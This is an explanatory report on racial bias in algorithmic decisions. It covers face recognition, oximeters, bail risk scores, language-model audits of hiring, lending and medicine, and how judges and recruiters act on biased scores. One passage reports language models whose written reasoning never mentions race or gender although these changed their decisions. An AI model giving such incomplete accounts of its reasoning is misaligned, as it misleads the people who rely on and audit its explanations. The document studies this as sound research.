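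Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. Police forces had their own reason to prefer a lower threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects.

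A false match in these searches mainly affects the person whose custody photo the software returns, who may become a suspect. Officers are supposed to check the candidates. The test did not measure how many errors they would catch, but they do miss some. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

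A later test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), used video of the same volunteers in London streets. It evaluated a different kind of system, which compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognized ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, a difference that could be due to chance. With a watchlist of 180,000, it gave false alerts for only three volunteers, an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. At thresholds of 50 or lower, false alerts differed significantly by ethnicity and gender.

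The laboratory considers the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because it found no statistically significant differences there. That is encouraging, but three false alerts are too few to show whether the rates are equal. The UK Home Office similarly says that the algorithm replacing the Cognitec software has "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. How much that finding shows also depends on how small a difference the test could have detected.

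Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that an earlier test, in 2023, of software the London police used also found significantly more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. The US standards agency NIST runs a continuing comparison of commercial face-matching algorithms. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic gaps persisted in the September 2026 results even though the top-ranked algorithms had changed.

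None of these tests identifies the cause of the gaps. Too few Black women in the training images could produce the Cognitec results, but so could cameras that capture less detail in darker skin. Better software can probably narrow the gaps. The police database was running version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). More varied training images would help if under-representation is the cause, but if the cameras are losing detail, adding more images with the same flaw would help much less.

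### Instruments that misread one group

A measuring device can introduce bias before a model makes any prediction. Pulse oximeters, for example, clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through it. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin.

Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen level of 88%, and the device reads 88% for the patient with lighter skin and 91% for the patient with darker skin. A hospital that sends help only when a reading falls below 90% would miss the second patient. Unlike the random error in the credit example, this error goes in one direction, so averaging many readings would not remove it.

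Measuring oxygen directly in blood from an artery would reveal the error. An audit that used the oximeter reading as its measure of low oxygen would miss it, because the same error would be in both the input and the label. With accurate labels and enough patients, a model could learn to correct for the error, but only if it had some information about skin tone. A better oximeter would prevent the error.

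### Outcomes that never happened

Selective labels can distort a model even if the court's records are correct, because the outcomes cover only defendants whom judges released. Judges can base that decision on things they see at a hearing that aren't in the data.

Suppose 100 defendants from each of two groups have identical files. In each group, 40 would miss court or be arrested again if released. Judges treat Group B more harshly, but in both groups they are fairly good at detaining the riskier people.

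| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Detained | 10 | 40 |
| Detained who would have committed misconduct | 8 | 24 |
| Released | 90 | 60 |
| Released who commit misconduct | 32 (36%) | 16 (27%) |

A developer who trained a separate model for each group would conclude that Group B is safer, because the judges had already detained more of its riskier members. The result could be reversed in another court. If the judges had detained members of Group B at random, 40% of its released members would have committed misconduct, and Group B would have looked slightly riskier than Group A.

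The missing outcomes also distort audits. If an auditor relied on released defendants, a score that correctly gave everyone a 40% risk would seem to overestimate Group B's risk by 13 points and Group A's by only 4. The auditor would find bias against Group B in this accurate score and approve a model that had learned the false difference. Blattner and Nelson could partly avoid this problem because rejected mortgage applicants have other debts, but detained defendants have no comparable record.

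### New York's judges

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) presents a way to estimate the missing outcomes. In New York City, the assignment of bail judges to defendants is close to random because it depends mostly on who is working at that court at that time. Judges therefore see similar defendants on average, but some release many more of them than others do.

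If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so for each judge the researchers plotted the release rate against the misconduct rate among released defendants. They extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct rose steadily from 30% for judges who release 70% of defendants to 33% for those who release 85%, the line would reach 36% at full release.

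The study used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The researchers estimated that 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if everyone had been released. Among the defendants judges released, the rates were 27% and 34%.

They used the same method to test an algorithm that they had trained on released defendants without using race. They measured discrimination as the gap in release recommendations between White and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In terms of error rates, this is

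Δ = (1 − *μ*) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants) + *μ* × (FNR for White defendants − FNR for Black defendants),

where *μ* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. A positive value means that the algorithm is harsher on Black defendants.

When the algorithm recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released, it recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among people with the same misconduct potential, the gap was still 7.9 points. A simpler model, similar to the tools courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points.

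Most of the gap came from defendants who would have committed misconduct, meaning they would have missed court or been arrested. The study's estimates imply that the algorithm recommended releasing about 65% of the White defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the racial difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

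Whether this gap amounts to discrimination depends on the definition, because the difference in estimated base rates could produce some of it by itself. Arnold and colleagues deliberately count disparities that come from accurate predictions as discrimination, while Corbett-Davies and Goel would not consider those disparities unfair in themselves. The near-random assignment of judges also can't remove any label bias from the arrest records.

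The missing outcomes had little effect on the New York audit. Using only released defendants gave a gap 1.2 points lower than the corrected figure, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. This suggests the error is small where courts release most defendants, but it could be much larger where a court releases, or a lender approves, only a small share of people.

### The inputs behind the gap

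In a later paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced the disparity to individual inputs. For a score that adds up weighted inputs, the gap in average scores between Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential is

Δ = Γ₁*β*₁ + Γ₂*β*₂ + …,

where *β* is the weight on an input and Γ is the difference in that input between Black and White defendants with the same potential. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than White defendants with the same potential, and a conviction adds 20 points to the score. That input then adds two points to the gap.

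The researchers built a conventional model from 12 facts about defendants' charges and records. Nearly all of these inputs raised Black defendants' scores relative to those of White defendants with the same potential, and the total gap was 2.5 percentage points. Past bias in policing or prosecution could cause such differences, but they don't prove it. In Long's example of predicting height from stride length, men under six feet probably have longer strides than women under six feet, even when both groups are measured correctly.

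Correcting the model for selective labels reduced its average squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. To remove the gap, the researchers subtracted Γ from each input for Black defendants before fitting the model. The resulting model was 12.1% more accurate than the conventional one. The researchers call this result a "free lunch", but the gain came from the correction for selective labels, and removing the gap slightly reduced accuracy. The adjustment also uses race explicitly, so its legal status is unclear.

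The method requires near-random assignment and enough lenient decision-makers. Some New York judges released 85% of defendants or more, so the line did not have to extend far. With stricter judges, the estimate would depend much more on the line keeping the same shape beyond the data.

### When nobody can fill in the gaps

Many institutions have no random assignment to use, so some researchers assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that released and detained people with the same recorded facts would behave alike. This is hard to believe when judges act on information outside the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows what an auditor can still conclude without that assumption.

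One method for yes-or-no outcomes measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by how similar the share of people flagged is across groups. Missing outcomes, which could be anything, can affect only the accuracy measure, because the fairness measure doesn't use outcomes.

A group might have 1,000 people, with outcomes missing for 300. If the current rule is wrong about 200 of the other 700, its error rate could be from 20%, if it is right about everyone whose outcome is missing, to 50%, if it is wrong about all of them. If a proposed alternative is wrong about 120 of the 700, its error rate is between 12% and 42%. These ranges overlap, so it seems unclear which rule makes fewer errors.

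But the same outcomes are missing for both rules, so among those 300 people, the rules' error counts can differ only because of people they classify differently. Suppose there are 50 such people. The worst case for the alternative is that the current rule is right about all 50. The alternative then makes 50 more errors than the current rule among people with missing outcomes but 80 fewer among the rest, so it is better by at least 30 errors whatever the missing outcomes are. If the rules classified 100 of the 300 differently, the auditor couldn't tell which was better.

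Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to every possible rule that uses the same inputs. They assume that the current rule is right about every missing outcome and test whether it can still be improved. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if it can, a single alternative makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in the shares flagged, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The result could matter in US employment law, where a practice that causes unequal results can be unlawful if the employer could use a less discriminatory alternative that works as well.

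The draft, dated October 2026, doesn't yet apply the method to real data. Its fairness measure is also narrow, because flagging equal shares of two groups can be a poor goal if their needs or risks differ. And passing the test shows only that the current rule might be impossible to improve, since the test resolves every uncertainty in that rule's favor.

More records of the same kind won't resolve those doubts, because they leave out the same people. Arnold and colleagues describe the ideal remedy as an experiment that reveals the outcomes of a random sample. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. A court would find this harder to justify, since it would have to release some people a judge considered dangerous.

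## Can a language model be racially biased with no outcome data behind its judgement?

The risk scores described so far came from models that developers had fitted to recorded outcomes, even when the records were wrong or incomplete. An employer can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model's answer can depend on the applicant's race even if the employer has no record of how earlier applicants turned out.

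A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers then tune it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its responses. Neither stage normally uses outcomes for the decision the employer wants to make. With COMPAS, an auditor could check how much of the racial gap in scores matched a gap in recorded arrests. A language model's assessment of an applicant has no outcome label or measured base rate to compare it with. The training text may include statistics on crime or credit, so a model could learn something like a base rate, but the text also includes stereotypes, and it is hard to tell which shaped an answer.

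Researchers therefore ask a narrower question that needs no outcome data: does the answer change when only the person's apparent race changes?

### How a paired test works

Economists developed the paired test to study human employers. They sent out made-up applications that were identical except for a Black-sounding or White-sounding name, and counted the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same method to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026.

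They started with about 6,000 real US job postings and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The researchers showed the model one application at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to offer a phone interview. This produced 24,024 pairs of answers per model. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, gave these:

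| Answers to the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both names | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only for the White-sounding name | 953 |
| "Yes" only for the Black-sounding name | 443 |

The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, or about 698 each way. A result as uneven as 953 to 443 would almost never happen by chance.

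Since only the name in the application changes, the name must have caused the gap. But when Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names they had chosen for *AgentFairBench*, they found that the names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly and also gave an impression of social class that varied with race. A gap between names can therefore be partly a reaction to class.

The test also misses any bias that enters through the rest of the file. If discrimination has left Black applicants with shorter work histories, a model that puts too much weight on work history will harm them, but the test can't detect this because it gives both applicants the same history. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that ignored names and chose applicants by résumé length would pass.

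A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and this random variation can be mistaken for racial bias. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues gave each profile six different names and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. They later realized that the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so almost all of the apparent disparity was noise.

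### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used dialect as the signal of race. They showed models short texts in African American English or standard English, such as a sentence beginning "I be so happy" and its equivalent, "I am so happy", and asked about the person who had said each one. The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old.

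When asked to match speakers with occupations, the models linked standard English with jobs such as professor and psychologist, and African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The more strongly they associated an occupation with African American English, the less prestigious it tended to be. In imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. These figures show that dialect alone could change the models' answers, but they don't predict what would happen in a real trial, because no court would decide a case on a sentence or two of unrelated text.

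The same models produced much more positive associations when asked about African Americans directly. The researchers call associations that appear when race is named *overt* and those that appear in response to dialect *covert*. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, to see how that training affected each kind. They scored the adjectives each model most associated with the group on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

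| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the overt associations became much more positive, while the change in the covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models also had weaker overt prejudice but stronger covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to developers, who know to filter open racism out of the training text and discourage it during tuning but have no comparable measures against prejudice about dialect. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 can't prove this, since the two models may differ in other ways.

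Newer models show the same split between names and dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When short biographies differed only in the person's name, every model was more likely to call people with Black names hireable, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But every model was less likely to call the writer of a short self-introduction hireable if it was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 points, even though only the dialect differed.

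The dialect experiment used only 15 pairs of introductions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Some of the gap may be a reaction to informal writing in general, although Hofmann and colleagues tested that explanation on the older models and found it insufficient. In the name experiment, some models rated people with Black names as more hireable, but most of those models also rated them as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg suggests that tuning has overcorrected the models' judgments of hireability, which auditors check most often.

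### Hiring

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap economists had found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. None of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favored White names. Seven clearly favored Black names, two did so weakly, and four had no significant gap.

| Model | Released | Gap in interview offers |
|---|---|---|
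| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points toward White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points toward Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 3.01 points toward Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | not significant |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The results for the later models are consistent enough to be convincing, but only one model represents the earlier generation.

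Tuning is a likely cause of the bias in favor of Black applicants. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models made-up candidates for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's race. The tuned models selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates (for example, 43.2% of the time instead of 40%), about the same advantage as eight extra months of education. The researchers could compare ten of the tuned models with their untuned versions, and tuning had increased the advantage about fivefold.

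However, the untuned models' choices barely depended on the candidates' qualifications either. Tuning made the effect of each qualification roughly three to five times as large. Much of the growth in the effect of race may therefore have come from the tuned models responding more strongly to everything in the file.

Other hiring audits have found smaller effects or opposite ones. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave lower scores to Black men. In their own experiment, they wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the names, pronouns, memberships and descriptions, and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions estimates 1% to 3% higher, but racial differences varied from model to model. The design may have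 blurred the racial comparison, because four models asked to identify the applicant's group almost always recognized the Black versions but only 8% of the White ones.

Morla and colleagues found that names typical of White men received the lowest scores in four of their hiring comparisons. The effect was less than a third of the typical variation between repeated runs, so it would rarely change whether someone got an interview.

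### Lending

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favored Black applicants more than any other model did in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, but in a mortgage test it was the harshest of four models on minority neighborhoods. For *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real 2023 mortgage applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five US states. They made a second version of each application by replacing the neighborhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighborhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. The prompt gave the minority share of the neighborhood's population but not the applicant's race.

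Across the 8,373 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often for every group in every state. The largest gap was in New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White neighborhoods. A finance-specialized version of Llama had gaps of up to 13 points, Qwen2.5-7B had smaller ones, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had almost none.

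These are small models. Lenders had denied all of the original applications, so the denial rates don't represent ordinary applicants. The matched neighborhoods could also differ slightly in income, which may explain a little of the gap but is unlikely to explain 20 points.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, ran a simpler experiment on open models available in July 2024. The prompt described a Black or White man with a given credit score seeking a bank loan. At low scores, Mistral v0.3 suggested higher interest rates for Black men than for White men, and the gap mostly disappeared above a score of 650. But the model's confidence in approving loans at low scores was higher for Black men, so an auditor who tested only approvals would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only interest rates.

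Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that banks do not normally let a language model decide on loans, and they present the experiment as a worst case. Their finding doesn't hold for every model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 percentage points more often.

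### Medicine

The most thorough null result comes from pain treatment, where human doctors have a long record of undertreating Black patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave six cases they had prepared and 50 written by clinicians to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They signaled race and sex with either a label or a name, and compared each patient with a White man who had the same condition. None of the 1,386 comparisons across all the models was significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

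For ratings of pain, this is good evidence that any bias was small, because the data ruled out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid prescriptions is much weaker, because the first part of the study, on four models, could have missed a racial gap of 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than race did. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

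Studies of other medical decisions have found racial differences. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier work, describes a test in which GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a much larger experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

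It is unclear whom that last result harms, because faster care could help a patient but an unnecessary procedure could injure one. With 1.7 million responses, the experiment could detect differences far too small for the pain study to find, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Why the audits disagree

The way a user's race is signaled explains some of the disagreement. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. They signaled race with a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement, and measured how each signal changed the answer to each question.

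The way a prompt conveyed race mattered more than which race it conveyed. When the type of signal stayed the same, the effects for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. If models were responding to race itself, different signals of the same race should have similar effects. Names from different lists did, with a correlation of 0.99, but the effects of African American English had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of other signals that the user was Black. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favorable answers for Black users and others to less favorable ones.

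Stating that someone is Black, using a name that suggests it and writing in a dialect are therefore better treated as three separate tests. Developers can anticipate the first two most easily. Keita and colleagues' mixed results on race may be partly due to combining several signals, which could have pushed the answers in different directions.

The type of answer requested from the model also matters. Young and Matthews describe a 2026 replication across hiring, lending and medical triage, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Applications differed only by name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as race did.

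The wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a posting led some models to favor non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalize them. An employer who tested a model on one posting would not know how it would behave on another.

### From short prompts to realistic ones

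Many findings of no racial bias come from short, artificial prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such findings hold in a more realistic task. They first used real information technology résumés with a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, and found racial gaps close to zero, as in earlier studies.

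They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and kept the warning. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the top-10% test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Every significant gap favored Black candidates. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description.

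One possible reason for such changes is that a yes-or-no test detects bias only near the threshold. Suppose a candidate's race shifts a model's assessment by two points out of 100, and the model accepts anyone above 50. Race then changes the decision only for candidates within two points of 50. If a prompt makes the model accept almost everyone, few candidates are that close to the threshold, and the test shows almost no gap. A stricter prompt could move the threshold to the middle of the candidates' scores and reveal a much larger gap, even though race affects each assessment by the same amount. Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation, and it would not account for every change they saw.

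Karvonen and Marks's results are a good reason to doubt that a null result on a short prompt applies to a working hiring system. GPT-5.4-mini showed no racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test, but the prompt had no company culture text or quota, and the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning. Young and Matthews warn that their null result comes from a single prompt with a fixed answer format. Karvonen and Marks tested models that are no longer current, and their prompts were still simpler than real screening because they left out detailed job descriptions.

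Removing names would not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and added membership in a college alumni group, models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### What the stated reasons leave out

An employer may not be able to find a model's racial bias by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

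Arcuschin and colleagues searched for such omissions automatically. They had one language model suggest details that might affect a decision, changed those details in pairs of applications, and checked whether the tested model cited them. They counted an influence as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its answer changed. In hiring, loans and university admissions, the unstated racial effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and all favored minority applicants.

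Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned race unusually often. One race-related detail appeared in 67.5% of them, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention doesn't show what effect the detail had. The responses sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favor and sometimes described it as irrelevant, and a detail can influence a model's judgement even when the response describes it as irrelevant.

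A model can also give unequal reasons for equal decisions. US mortgage lenders report standard reasons for a denial, which show applicants what to fix before applying again. Agarwal and colleagues looked at pairs where a model had denied both versions of an application. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in denials, but for most of the groups and states tested it gave significantly more reasons when the application came from a minority neighborhood, so the same applicant would seem to have more problems to fix.

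Some employers may use a language model only to summarize résumés, leaving the decision to a recruiter or another model. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly a million such summaries from four models. The facts stayed mostly the same when the applicant's name changed, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favoring one group, so an audit that compared only average hiring rates could miss it.

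Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias inside several open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. They found a pattern of activity that represents how expert a user is. Race, gender and social class affected this pattern even when the models' answers showed no gap, and altering the pattern directly changed the answers. An internal difference doesn't affect an applicant until it changes a decision. A new prompt could cause that, so an employer who changes the prompt should run the paired test again.

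## What happens once people act on a biased score?

Most institutions that use risk scores leave the final decision to a person, partly hoping the person will catch the score's mistakes. At the hospital with the cost-based algorithm, doctors corrected at most a little of its bias. Studies of hiring and sentencing are not much more encouraging. People rely on advice even when they say it doesn't matter to them, and when they depart from it, it is often for goals other than racial fairness. Their decisions can also shape the records used to train the next model.

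### Hiring with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct biased hiring advice. They recruited 575 people online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. Of the 575 participants, 528 provided usable data.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White, and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who passed over the fifth applicant therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

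Participants got no advice in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that seemed to come from an AI system but that the researchers had set. One set was neutral. Another was moderately biased, and its basic version copied the preference for White applicants that the researchers had measured in three language models. The last was severely biased and recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants.

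| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favors White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favors the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without biased advice, participants chose each group about equally often. With severely biased advice, they followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs, whichever group it favored. With moderately biased advice, their choices closely matched the recommendations, with no statistically significant difference.

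Some participants said the recommendations had not been important to them, but severe bias could still change their choices. Bias that matched common stereotypes, such as recommending only White applicants for high-status jobs, moved their choices by just 4 percentage points on average, while equally severe bias in the opposite direction moved them by 49 points. They may have recognized the bias that matched stereotypes and missed the other kind.

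The main applicants were equally qualified and participants had to favor one group, so following the advice settled a tie without requiring them to choose a less qualified applicant. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. Most participants were also not experienced recruiters, and all the applicants were men. But ties and near-ties are common when many people apply for a job, and the experiment gives little reason to expect a human reviewer to correct a model's bias in those cases.

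### Judges in Virginia

Judges have more training than the participants in an online experiment, and their decisions have real consequences. In July 2002, Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud felonies. The legislature wanted to keep the least risky quarter of them out of jail or prison. If a defendant's score was low enough, the sheet sent to the judge had a check mark beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

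Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed this recommendation in 44% of cases. It still had an effect. Defendants who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than similar defendants who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. (Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, so prosecutors also had a large influence on the sentences.)

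Judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a score, more than the 9 points added by five or more past incarcerations. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the courts adopted the score, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

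The scores also disadvantaged Black defendants. When the state's sentencing guidelines recommended prison, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Past incarceration contributed most to the racial gap in scores, followed by employment, gender and marital status.

Even so, the researchers found no change in the statewide racial gap in sentences. A likely reason is that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so the score added little to the gap. The estimate is also imprecise, and the researchers could have missed an increase of as much as 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to White defendants'.

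Judges' discretion favored young defendants but not Black defendants. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published study compares defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, adjusting for differences between judges. Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than White defendants', while those of defendants under 23 were about 23% shorter than those of older defendants. Case details missing from the data could explain some of these differences, but if judges had been correcting for a score that was too harsh on Black people, one would expect Black defendants' sentences to be shorter than White defendants'.

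Stevenson and Doleac then looked at the half of judges whose decisions seemed to depend most on the score. Among these judges, the racial gap did grow. Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to White defendants', and their relative chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, although the incarceration result was only borderline significant.

In a simulation, the racial gap in incarceration would have grown by 3.7 points if every judge had followed every recommendation. The estimated increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers assumed that low-risk defendants facing prison would get a short jail term instead of no incarceration. A racial gap in scores does more harm when a court treats defendants with high and low scores very differently.

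### Kentucky and the judge's own risk

Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976. In June 2011, it also began recommending that judges not require money bail from lower-risk defendants. Albright used this change to test two theories about why judges follow advice. If a recommendation only helps judges predict misconduct, this one should have had no effect, because the state was already using the scores. If it also protects judges from blame when a released defendant commits a crime, they should have become more lenient toward lower-risk defendants. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025) reports that the recommendations did change bail decisions, which fits the second theory.

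Evidence from Virginia is similar. Its separate score for sex offenders could only raise the guidelines' recommended maximum sentence. Yet after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges could cite a low score if the public objected to a lenient sentence. If they are right, a racial gap in scores affects whose release a judge can defend to the public as well as whom the judge considers dangerous.

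Racial gaps can also grow because some courts use a score more than others. Stevenson and Doleac cite two studies as finding that racial gaps widened after courts adopted pretrial scores, largely because of this uneven use. One is Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), which also used Kentucky data.

Suppose one county has 80 White and 20 Black low-risk defendants, and another has 20 White and 80 Black ones. At first, judges in both counties release half of each racial group without money bail. The state then recommends releasing all low-risk defendants without money bail. Judges in the first county raise their release rate to 90% for both groups, while judges in the second ignore the advice. Across the two counties, 82% of White defendants and 58% of Black defendants are now released without money bail. This 24-point gap arises even though no judge treats Black and White defendants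 differently and the score is identical for everyone.

### When patrols produce the data

Police departments use predictive policing software to forecast where crime will happen and decide where to patrol. Officers then record crimes in the places they visit, and those records go into the next forecast.

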